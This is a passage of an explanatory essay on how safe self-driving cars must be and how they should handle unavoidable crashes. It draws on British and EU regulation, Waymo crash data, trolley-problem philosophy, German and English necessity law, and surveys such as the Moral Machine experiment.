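- a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault; or
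- something better than the average human driver, measured overall.

Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use. The Law Commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

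A car can meet one of the three standards and fail another. A car that never causes a crash but does nothing to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes would meet the second and could fail the first. One that sometimes makes a mistake no careful person would make could still meet the third if it had few enough crashes overall. But the machine wouldn't fail any of the three just for hitting the pedestrian at 18 metres, because a careful driver would have hit the pedestrian too, probably without being at fault, and a single crash hardly affects an average.

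The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. The draft principles set the standard at "equivalent", as a minimum. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined the higher level, and that demanding more than the international rules could delay vehicles that would save lives. In a summary of earlier evidence, which the Department published on the same day as the draft principles, several respondents said that the public expects more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, and pointed to the stricter standards for trains and aircraft.

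### Behaviours or crash statistics?

The Department also had to decide how anyone would show that a vehicle meets the standard. It chose to describe behaviours rather than adopt a suggested numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Its ten draft principles include keeping control of the vehicle, obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and adapting to the weather. Participants in public workshops also readily described careful and competent driving as a set of behaviours, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark.

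For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This is more concrete than the British phrase because real people have met the entry requirement, and an assessor can compare the machine's driving with theirs.

There is a strong practical case against a numerical safety standard, because serious crashes are rare and a small fleet produces too little evidence to test it. The European Commission gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet meets this target, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. The EU's small-series scheme allows 1,500 vehicles of one type to be registered each year. A fleet of that size running ten hours a day would take five and a half years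 to accumulate those hours, but regulators have to decide before the vehicles are on the road.

Judging vehicles by their behaviour also has a weakness. A driving test works for people because human abilities tend to occur together. An examiner who watches someone drive well for an hour can safely assume that this person would also recognize a child in a dinosaur costume. Software might drive just as smoothly for that hour and still fail to recognize the child. The Department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers overall, but only crash data can confirm this. The Act requires ministers to report on the fleet's safety every year, so regulators can approve a vehicle based on its behaviour and later use safety statistics to decide whether it should stay on the road.

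Waymo has already driven enough miles for such statistics. The Department cites the company's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than for the overall driving population.

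These results easily meet the Law Commissions' third standard, at least where Waymo drives. They don't directly test the first, because the comparison group includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful and competent drivers have half as many serious crashes as average, Waymo's 85 per cent reduction would be a 70 per cent reduction compared with them (0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3). The advantage would disappear only if careful drivers had 85 per cent fewer serious crashes than average. So Waymo is probably safer than careful drivers too, but another company's software could be safer than the average driver and less safe than a careful one. The draft British principles address this by specifying that any human data should come from unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers.

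### "Ought" implies "can"

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. This is why we don't blame the careful driver who hits the pedestrian at 18 metres. But the principle excuses only those who lack the ability. A lifeguard who stays on the beach while a child drowns can't use the excuse that a non-swimmer couldn't have saved the child. In the same way, the fact that a person needed 23 metres to stop doesn't excuse a machine that could have stopped in 15.5.

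This argument seems to penalize good engineering. If each machine had to do everything it could, a manufacturer that cut its car's reaction time from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds would become responsible for crashes that a slower competitor could call unavoidable. A common technical standard, like the EU's, avoids this problem by assuming the same reaction time for every car, but regulators would have to update it as technology improves.

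If the duties fall on the people who build and approve the machine, we should ask what they could have done. They could have fitted better sensors, or made the car slow down next to parked lorries. At about 42 km/h, even the human driver would have stopped within 18 metres. Whether a crash was avoidable therefore depends on how far back we look. Regulation 157's first model takes the car's speed as given and covers only what happens after the danger appears. A careful driver allows for danger before it appears, and under the British principle on anticipating hazards, machines should do the same.

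The best argument for keeping the human limit is that demanding more could lead to more deaths. If a machine is safer than careful drivers but not as safe as it could be, banning it leaves people with human drivers, many of whom are not careful. This is a good reason to use the careful driver as the threshold for letting vehicles onto the road, but a much weaker reason to excuse a particular crash. A regulator can approve a car because it is at least as safe as a careful driver and still require the manufacturer to fix a fault that made it hit someone it could have avoided.

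The principle also has to work the other way, because people can do some things that machines can't, or can't do reliably. A driver can tell from a glance whether a pedestrian has seen the car, or understand a police officer who improvises a hand signal. If "ought" implies "can", a machine without these abilities might seem to be excused from using them.

We should not accept this excuse, because the manufacturer could have kept the machine away from places where it would need the missing ability. We likewise don't excuse a driver whose poor eyesight keeps them from seeing a cyclist at dusk, since they could have stayed at home. Accordingly, under the draft British principles, vehicles should drive themselves only within the limits of their design, and Regulation 157 bars its lane-keeping systems from roads with pedestrians and cyclists. We can therefore demand more of a machine that has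 superior abilities, and limit where it may drive if it lacks others.

Restrictions don't solve every problem, since pedestrians sometimes walk onto motorways. A vehicle that can't interpret a situation can usually slow down or stop, but a stopped car can cause harm by blocking an ambulance. Designers have to plan for this before the vehicle is on the road.

Better abilities also make some hard cases disappear. Suppose a cyclist is beside the car when the pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead. The human driver has to hit the pedestrian or swerve into the cyclist, while the machine can stop in time. At 12 metres, neither can stop in time. With the same figures as before, the human would hit the pedestrian at 47 km/h and the machine at 26 km/h. The could standard requires the machine to brake as hard as it can, but doesn't settle whether the car should also swerve. The EU's ban on weighing personal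 characteristics rules out only some reasons for choosing between the pedestrian and the cyclist.

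## What should a person do, and does the answer carry over to a machine?

Even when a car brakes as hard as it can, someone may have to decide whether it should also swerve, and towards whom. If the standard is what a person should do, the answer comes from moral argument and law. Both developed around human beings, who act under pressure and whose own lives may be at risk, so a rule that suits a driver may not suit a machine.

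### One crash, several verdicts

Suppose a driver comes round a bend and finds three people in the lane, too close for the car to stop. One pedestrian is on the pavement. If the driver brakes in the lane, each of the three has a 40 per cent chance of dying, or 1.2 deaths on average. If the driver swerves onto the pavement, the car loses less speed and the pedestrian has a 70 per cent chance of dying, or 0.7 deaths on average. The figures are made up, but they show how the main theories differ.

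The simplest theory is that the driver should minimize harm. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham, who thought the right action produces the greatest happiness of the greatest number and wanted decision-makers to be impartial. On this view, the driver should steer onto the pavement. But counting deaths is only a rough version of the theory. Martin and colleagues point out that a utilitarian should save one biochemist who is about to cure a deadly disease rather than five other people. And if cars routinely steered onto pavements, people could become afraid to walk on them, a harm that a count of deaths in one crash leaves out.

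Under the doctrine of double effect, whether the driver may swerve depends on what the driver intends. The doctrine permits a harmful act if the act isn't wrong in itself, the harm is neither the goal nor the means to it, and the good achieved is important enough. A driver who swerves doesn't need the pedestrian, since the manoeuvre would work even better on an empty pavement. The doctrine therefore permits the swerve if saving half a life on average is a good enough reason, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. It would forbid the driver from aiming at a pedestrian to slow the car down.

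Foot preferred another explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. Her tram driver will injure someone either way, so two duties not to injure conflict, and the driver should do the least injury. By the same reasoning, the car should go onto the pavement.

The verdict changes if nobody is driving. Suppose a parked car is rolling down a hill with one passenger in the back, who can just reach the wheel, and the odds are the same as before. By doing nothing, the passenger fails to help three people, but steering onto the pavement would probably kill someone. On Foot's ranking, the passenger should leave the wheel alone.

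Thomson's 1985 view was more permissive. She thought a bystander may redirect a threat from more people to fewer, as long as the means they use don't themselves violate anyone's rights. On this view, the passenger may turn the wheel and steer onto the pavement, but shoving someone in front of the car would be wrong.

Thomson reversed this position in *Turning the Trolley* (2008), after giving the bystander a third option of turning the trolley on themselves. The equivalent in the runaway car would be a steep drop on the other side of the road that would kill only the passenger. Thomson argued that someone who isn't willing to sacrifice themselves can't decently sacrifice a stranger. Morality doesn't require either the passenger or the pedestrian to die for the three people in the road, so the passenger may go over the edge or do nothing, but may not steer onto the pavement. Thomson thought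 steering onto the pavement would still be wrong if there were no drop, because the pedestrian would still have no duty to die. She continued to treat drivers differently, since a driver who stays in lane kills people.

Contractualists look for rules that everyone could accept. In T. M. Scanlon's version, a rule is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it, and people can object only on their own behalf. The pedestrian's objection to a 70 per cent risk is stronger than any one person's objection to a 40 per cent risk, so the driver should brake in the lane. Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) reaches the same verdict by starting from John Rawls's question of what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Leben assumes they would guard against the worst outcome, so the car should maximise the lowest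 chance of survival (a rule called maximin). That chance is 60 per cent if the car stays in lane and 30 per cent if it swerves.

Maximin has an obvious weakness. If there were ten people in the lane instead of three, braking would kill four people on average, but maximin would still require it.

The veil of ignorance can lead to rules other than maximin. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that people behind it would give themselves an equal chance of being anyone. With four people at risk, your chance of dying is then 30 per cent if the car brakes in the lane and 17.5 per cent if it takes the pavement, so you would choose the pavement. Martin and colleagues also favour equal chances, to make people's choices impartial. Leben and Harsanyi therefore disagree about how cautious people should be when they don't know who they will be.

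Other philosophers object to deciding by numbers at all. John Taurek argued in 1977 for tossing a coin, which gives everyone the same chance of being spared. Tobey Scharding's *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (2021) argues that killing the smaller group because of numbers alone disrespects the people in it, and defends an algorithm that would probably kill fewer people without relying on numbers alone. A weighted lottery is one way to do this. Each of the four people gets one ticket, so the car spares the three people in the lane three times out of four. This results in 0.825 deaths on average, compared with 0.95 for a coin toss and 0.7 for always taking the pavement. Using the lottery for fairness, instead of always taking the pavement, therefore adds about one death in every eight such crashes.

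### Lawful, or only excusable

Courts judge people after they have made their choice. A justification makes an otherwise criminal act lawful, as when someone kills in self-defence. An excuse leaves the act unlawful but spares the person from punishment, as when a bank clerk hands over the bank's money at gunpoint. Necessity, the claim that breaking the law was the only way to avoid a greater evil, can be either a justification or an excuse.

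Schuster (2023), in *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, discusses an example that the jurist Hans Welzel published in 1951. A freight train is about to hit a full passenger train. A switchman diverts it onto a siding, where it kills several track workers. Section 34 of the German criminal code justifies this only if the interest he protects "substantially outweighs" the one he sacrifices. German lawyers generally hold that no number of lives outweighs another life, so the switchman acts unlawfully, although he could lawfully have diverted the train into a flock of sheep.

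The distinction also affects what other people may do. Because the switchman's act is at most excusable, a track worker who saw what was happening would have the right to stop him by force in self-defence. If the act were lawful, the worker would have no such right.

Section 35 excuses people who break the law to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them from a present danger to life, limb or liberty. It doesn't cover the switchman, who saved strangers. Most German scholars would excuse him under an unwritten rule, but its status in the courts is uncertain. The closest precedents are the postwar cases of doctors who had handed over psychiatric patients to the Nazi killing programme and claimed they had given up a few to save the rest. In many cases this was a lie. Where the courts could not rule out a real conflict, they occasionally spared the doctor punishment, but Schuster found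 no such decision by the Federal Supreme Court after 1949.

A driver who swerves onto the pavement to save three strangers is in the switchman's position. But if the driver swerves because the only alternative is a fatal drop, section 35 probably applies. German law therefore gives a firmer excuse to drivers who save themselves than to drivers who save three other people. This makes more sense if we see an excuse as a response to the pressure on the driver rather than a grade for the choice. Unless the driver's own negligence led to the danger, Schuster expects few prosecutions in either case, because people in a crash react by reflex.

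### The hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that would have let its air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane before it hit a building. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006. It held that if the state killed the passengers "as a means to save others", it would be treating them as objects and violating their right to life and human dignity.

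The ruling didn't protect the hijackers, who had chosen to put their own lives at risk. The court also declined to decide whether a pilot who shot down the plane anyway would be guilty of a crime, so the pilot could still be excused.

The passengers would probably have died within minutes anyway, which makes this case harder than that of the pedestrian on the pavement. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, finds the ruling sensible as a caution against acting on uncertain threats, since nobody can be sure that the hijackers will reach their target. She finds it less convincing as an absolute ban on reducing deaths when one group cannot be saved.

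Scholars also disagree about whether the ruling covers cars. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that a state protects road users when it regulates crash software, whereas it kills passengers when it shoots down a plane. She concludes that a state may require cars to minimize deaths but doesn't have to. But according to Schuster, many German authors think it would be illegal to program a car to save several people by steering at an innocent person on the pavement.

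### Necessity as a guide for programmers

For a long time, English law was as strict as German law. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a third who was probably dying. But in 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die. The stronger one had a 94 per cent chance of surviving the operation. Without it, doctors expected both to die within about six months.

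The twins' case matters for software because it shows that a court can justify a killing planned in advance. If necessity only excused people acting under extreme pressure, it could never cover such a decision. The circumstances were exceptional, though. The weaker twin was endangering her sister, through no fault of her own, and would have died soon anyway, and judges approved the operation beforehand.

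The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio has used cases like these to derive rules for automated vehicles. He hoped that people who disagree about moral theory might still agree on principles that courts have tested. He concludes that a car may damage property to protect people, but that software shouldn't systematically steer at people who would otherwise have been safe. He also thinks a public authority, preferably an elected one, should make such rules.

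This rules out the pavement. Part of his argument is that lives are incommensurable, meaning they can't be placed on a common scale. Better sensors and faster computers could eventually solve the problem if the only obstacle were a lack of information, but they make no difference if there is no such scale or if each person's right to life forbids the comparison.

Keeling replies in *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* that this answer fails to bring about the agreement it was meant to achieve. That doubt is reasonable, because a utilitarian rejects the claim that lives can't be added up and so won't be persuaded by an argument that relies on it. The legal cases are still useful examples of compromises that societies have accepted, but they don't let a designer avoid the moral dispute.

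### What changes when a programmer decides

Justifications can carry over to software, because they depend on whether the act was right. Excuses mostly can't, because they depend on the state of the person who acted, and a programmer at a desk isn't in shock or in danger. Schuster reports that, on the stricter German view, programmers and managers who chose to have a car steer at a pedestrian could face prosecution for manslaughter. Saying they hoped the situation would never arise wouldn't help them, because intention in German law includes accepting a death as a possible result, and a crash algorithm exists to deal with that possibility.

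The excuse of self-preservation also doesn't carry over to a machine. We forgive a driver who swerves away from a cliff and hits someone, because few people could do otherwise, but a car has no life to protect. Its owner can't easily use the excuse either, because section 35 requires a present danger, and someone who selects a "protect me first" setting in the garage faces none.

Thomson's 2008 argument also changes when a machine decides. A passenger at the wheel can ask whether they would accept the harm they are about to impose on someone else. The programmer can't put their own life in the pedestrian's place, and the software has no life to lose. The public as a whole could still be asked, but the question would then be which risks people would accept for themselves, much as it is behind the veil of ignorance.

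Foot's ranking gives a clearer answer for software than for people if an instruction to stay in lane is as much an act as an instruction to swerve. Schuster accepts that it is, and adds that on a curve it isn't obvious what "straight ahead" means. The programmer, like Foot's tram driver, therefore faces two conflicting duties not to kill, rather than a duty to help and a duty not to kill. Schuster compares the programmer to someone pushed forward in a stampede who has to step on one of two people on the ground, and whom the law shouldn't condemn for either choice.

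Schuster acknowledges that programmers can refuse to write the software, an important difference from the person in the stampede, who has to step somewhere. He replies that a refusal would achieve nothing, given that 2,562 people died on German roads in 2021 and human error causes most crashes. This is a good argument for building automated cars but not for any particular crash rule, since a car that always braked in its lane could save most of those lives.

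### Does everyone benefit in advance?

The most ambitious argument for minimizing deaths relies on the programmer deciding before any crash, when nobody knows who will be in the road and who will be on the pavement. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that a rule that reduces everyone's chance of dying therefore respects everyone's interests, including the eventual victim's. Schuster agrees and compares the rule to wearing a seat belt, which makes things worse in about 1 per cent of accidents but still benefits the wearer overall. On this view, the pedestrian isn't a mere means to save others, because the rule was for the pedestrian's benefit too.

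This argument depends on how likely you are to be each of the people at risk. In the crash on the bend, the pavement rule cuts your chance of dying from 30 to 17.5 per cent if you are equally likely to be any of the four. But people aren't equally likely to be in each position. Someone who never steps into traffic gains nothing from the rule and takes on a new risk. A seat belt is different because the person who bears its small risk also gets the benefit.

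The argument is therefore much stronger for choices between people in similar positions, such as the occupants of two cars, than for steering at people on the pavement. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds that it won't convince anyone who thinks some acts are forbidden whatever their consequences. A prohibition on torture, for example, still holds even if everyone could expect to be safer under a policy of torture.

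She suggests that lawmakers could instead decide which people bear the risk of a runaway car. They might forbid cars from ever leaving the road, or even their own lane. More people would die in cases where driving onto the pavement would have been less deadly, but people would know where they were safe. The ban would also treat the edge of the road like any other traffic rule, without comparing the worth of the people on either side.

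### What a manufacturer owes its passengers

A manufacturer has a relationship with its customers that a stranger at a railway switch doesn't have with the people on the tracks. Such a relationship can affect what a person may do, as in the 1842 American case *United States v. Holmes*. After a shipwreck, crew members threw 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that sailors owe their passengers more than they owe themselves, so any sailors who weren't needed to handle the boat had no right to save themselves at the passengers' expense. He added that the crew might have had a defence if they had drawn lots.

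Similarly, a driverless bus company shouldn't protect its staff at the expense of its passengers. But everyone in the lifeboat was either crew or a passenger, whereas a car can also kill people who never agreed to anything. A bodyguard may step in front of a bullet for a client, but may not pull a stranger into its path. Likewise, a manufacturer's contract with a customer can't reduce what the manufacturer owes to people outside that contract.

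Schuster gives two main arguments for favouring passengers anyway. The first is that human drivers already protect themselves by instinct, so society would lose nothing if cars did the same. The second is that buyers may avoid a car that might sacrifice them, and if this slowed the adoption of safer vehicles, more people could die. But passengers benefit most from the technology, so it seems unfair for them to pass the remaining danger on to others. Von Ungern-Sternberg compares the passenger with someone on a train or plane, who also has no say in what happens in an emergency. She would have the law require a random choice between one life and another, even if one of them is a passenger's. The rule would have to be compulsory because no manufacturer wants to be the only one selling an impartial car.

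Schuster objects that computers can't produce truly random numbers without an external physical source, and that a random decision isn't a better one. The first objection is weak because a lottery is fair as long as nobody can predict or influence whom it will select. The second counts against lotteries only if there is a better decision, which people who favour them deny when the stakes are equal.

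A manufacturer can still put its passengers first in ways that don't make the car more likely to hit a pedestrian, such as fitting better airbags or a stronger frame.

### Do people hold robots to different rules?

Malle and colleagues (2015) tested whether ordinary people expect the same of humans and robots. Participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine with four miners on board. Either a repairman or a repair robot could switch the train onto a side track, where it would kill one miner. The researchers concluded that people expected the robot to sacrifice the one miner more strongly than they expected the repairman to.

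Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, re-examined some of these data and ran new experiments in Japan and the United States. One experiment used the same story. In another, the agent could save the four people by opening a chute, which would drop a worker onto the tracks. The table shows how many people thought it permissible to sacrifice the one person.

| Story and participants | Robot may do it | Human may do it |
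|---|---|---|
| Switch, US (127 people, 2015 data) | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| Switch, Japan (464) | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| Chute, US (422) | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Chute, Japan (712) | 50.6% | 39.7% |

The American difference in the 2015 data could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared in the chute story. The Japanese participants, however, allowed the robot more, by about ten percentage points each time.

Blame followed a different pattern. In the chute story, people blamed the robot and the human about equally for acting (42.4 and 41.2 points on a slider from no blame to the most possible). They blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing (23.7 points versus 14.3). The extra blame for the robot's inaction was clearer in Japan than in the new American sample, where it could have been due to chance. But Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of American studies, with over 3,000 participants,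 that found the same pattern. The average effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Participants blamed even the robot much more for killing the one worker than for letting four die, so the results don't show that people want robots to be utilitarian. The results also leave out participants who said that a robot can't be a target of moral judgement. These were 19 per cent of the Japanese and 25 per cent of the Americans who read about the robot in the chute story.

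Other experiments suggest that people's judgements depend heavily on the scenario. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, used a rescue scenario in which doing nothing wasn't an option. Participants thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. In *AI in the Sky*, more than 80 per cent of participants thought the agent should launch a missile strike, whether it was a human drone pilot or a machine, but they blamed the two differently. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was human.

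*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023) is the study closest to a real crash. In its scenarios, a human driver or an autonomous car had to hit either an obstacle, killing the person inside the car, or one, two or five pedestrians. Participants rated the action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). Human drivers averaged 3.64 and autonomous cars 3.18 in the first experiment, with 360 people, and 3.39 and 2.86 in the second, with 755. Human drivers were rated better whichever choice was made. In both experiments, participants preferred to sacrifice the person inside the car, even to save a single pedestrian, and this preference grew stronger as the number of pedestrians rose. It held for both human drivers and autonomous cars, and the small differences in this preference between the two in the first experiment didn't reappear in the second.

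People therefore seem to apply much the same rules to humans and machines, but to judge machines more harshly. Mayer and colleagues suggest this may be because it is easy to imagine being the driver and feeling torn. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) draws a related conclusion from more than 80 experiments, that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. If so, the public's reaction partly resembles the law's, since a legal excuse expresses sympathy for someone who had to choose in an instant.

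Sympathy is easy to manipulate, though. In their second experiment, Mayer and colleagues told a third group that the car had an intelligent driving system called "Alina", and used only that name from then on. Alina made the same choices as the unnamed car, but its average rating was 3.11, which closed almost half of the gap between the unnamed car and the human driver.

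## Can public opinion settle what the machine should do?

Moral theories differ on whom a car should hit, and so do courts in different countries. A government could instead ask the people who will share the road with the cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) did this on a very large scale in *The Moral Machine experiment*. They argued that simple principles like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics don't specify how a car should distribute harm between people, so societies need to agree on better ones. They also thought that ethicists' advice would be useless if it strayed too far from what the public would accept.

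### Forty million choices

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016, shows visitors a driverless car that can't stop in time, along with what happens if it stays on course and what happens if it swerves. Someone dies either way, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. They can't decline to choose or give both groups the same chance of surviving. Each visitor judges 13 of these dilemmas. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

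The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the number of people at risk and their age. To measure the effect of age, the researchers compared how often participants spared young characters and how often they spared old ones, averaging over everything else in the scene. In any single dilemma the young group might also be larger, or be crossing against the light, but these differences roughly cancel out over millions of varied scenes. For age, the result was

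P(spared if young) − P(spared if old) = 0.49

One group lives whenever the other dies, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Participants therefore spared the young about (1 + 0.49)/2 = 74.5 per cent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for all nine factors, using the differences that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) list in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*.

| Preference | Difference | How often participants followed it |
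|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| High social status over low | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues proposed the three strongest preferences as building blocks for discussing a universal machine ethics. But an average can't show how many people hold a preference. Participants would spare the young about 75 per cent of the time if everyone did so in three dilemmas out of four, or if half always did so and the other half ignored age. In the second case, half the public might want a car that ignores age.

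### Who answered, and where

The researchers sorted countries into three clusters by their answers. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, the Eastern cluster many Asian countries, and the Southern cluster Latin America and countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, where participants also favoured women and fit people more. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) points out that the three "universal" preferences aren't the strongest everywhere. In the East, sparing the lawful mattered more than sparing the young, and in the South high status mattered almost as much as youth.

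Some of these differences look more like effects of people's circumstances than moral insights. For example, participants in countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to spare high-status people. It would be strange to program cars in those countries to value the poor less because people there are used to inequality.

The participants also volunteered. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, men outnumbered women three to one among the half million who answered questions about themselves, and the most common age was 18. Savulescu and colleagues find this less worrying than it sounds, because the sample still included many thousands of people from other groups, and none of the nine preferences reversed with age, sex, education, income, politics or religion. This is a good answer to the worry about young men, but it doesn't account for people who closed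 the website because they didn't want to choose a victim.

### A car for other people to buy

Moral Machine participants judge what cars in general should do. People may answer differently when the car is their own. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) tested this with six online surveys of Americans.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimize deaths), the median answer for how to program cars was 85. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number who would be saved.

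The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding in the car, some of them with a relative. On average, even those with a relative on board still rated the sacrifice as moral. But their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between algorithms. A car that sacrificed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves.

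Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to rely on everyone else's restraint. Governments often solve such problems with a law that applies to everyone, as with vaccination. The last two surveys tested whether people would accept such a law for self-driving cars. In the fifth, 376 people were more willing to have the law require sacrifice from algorithms than from human drivers, but average support stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without the law and 21 with it.

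A law that made cars sacrifice their passengers could therefore lead to more deaths overall. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and the law would prevent another five. If the law delayed the cars by a year, it would take 200 years to make up for those 1,000 deaths.

This argument depends on the prediction that people would stay away. The participants rated cars that nobody could buy yet, just after reading about a crash in which the car could sacrifice them and, in some versions, their child. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves warn that these attitudes may not last. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, and few are likely to ask about its crash software before getting in.

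### Passengers, pedestrians and onlookers

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) tested whether people's answers depend on their role in the dilemma. In their first experiment, 325 people, mostly young women, imagined being the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car had to hit either an obstacle, killing its passenger, or the pedestrians, who numbered one, two, five or ten.

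Participants who imagined being a pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined being the passenger were the least willing, regardless of the number of pedestrians. Observers fell in between, but with five or more pedestrians, their answers were indistinguishable from those of participants in the pedestrian role. Across the experiments, a majority in every role agreed that the car should save several other people rather than the participant. The researchers also asked indirect questions to check whether participants were only trying to look unselfish, and found no sign of it.

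Mayer and colleagues describe a study by Frank and colleagues in which most participants wanted to save the pedestrian even when they took the passenger's point of view. So people seem less selfish when they judge what a car should do than when they imagine buying one.

A policy should not depend on whether a survey happened to reach more drivers or more pedestrians, so it makes sense to give more weight to preferences that people keep whether they imagine themselves in the car or on the street. The preference for saving a large group holds in both roles, but the choice between one passenger and one pedestrian depends much more on which role people imagine.

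### Letting people decline to choose

The Moral Machine's biggest weakness is that participants never get to say whether a factor should matter at all. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) imagine a version in which people must choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

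Bigman and Gray therefore added an equality option. In their first study, they randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to say which people a car should save, for example men or women. The other group could also answer that the car should treat both equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent would save the women. In the group with the equality option, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment.

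The wording unfairly favors the "treat equally" option, because the other two options both mention killing. A second study, with 843 Americans, used a blunter version of that option, in which the car decides "who to kill and who to save" without considering the difference between the groups. The table compares the answers about age and numbers.

| Third option | Spare the young | Ignore age | Spare more people | Ignore numbers |
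|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | not offered | 99.6% | not offered |
| "Treat equally" | 22.2% | 77.3% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Kill and save without considering the difference | 38.8% | 61.1% | 81.6% | 17.9% |

The first two rows describe similar groups of people, since participants were assigned questions at random. Roughly three-quarters of the participants would therefore spare the young if they had to choose, but would rather have the car ignore age. A forced choice shows which way people lean, which can differ from what they want a manufacturer to build.

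With the blunter wording, large majorities also wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and social status (84.7). The exception was lawfulness, as 53.1 per cent still preferred to spare law-abiding people. In a third study, with 993 people, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers who they are.

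The figure of 81.6 per cent for sparing more people is disputed. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair use it in a 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, to show that most people want to save the larger group even when they can choose equal treatment. In *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, Hölzer (2025) replies that the figures are reversed, because the table in Bigman and Gray's supplement gives 81.6 per cent for equal treatment and only 17.9 per cent for saving more lives.

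The mistake appears to be in the table. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair note that the figures for this question were accidentally reversed in the supplement, and that Bigman confirmed this to them. The main text fits their explanation. Bigman and Gray write there that obeying the law was the "only substantial departure" from the first study. If 81.6 per cent had chosen equal treatment, up from 39.7 per cent in the first study, they could hardly have overlooked the change. The 81.6 per cent therefore chose to save more lives.

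### The Moral Machine team replies

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the Moral Machine's creators argue that participants who thought age shouldn't matter could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect. They also point out that wording easily changes the answers. "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" describes the equality option just as accurately as "treat equally", but far fewer people would choose it. Even the milder change in Bigman and Gray's second study reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

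Their best evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each factor. The middle of the age slider, for example, meant valuing young and old equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the lawful remained strong. The most common position on gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians was equality.

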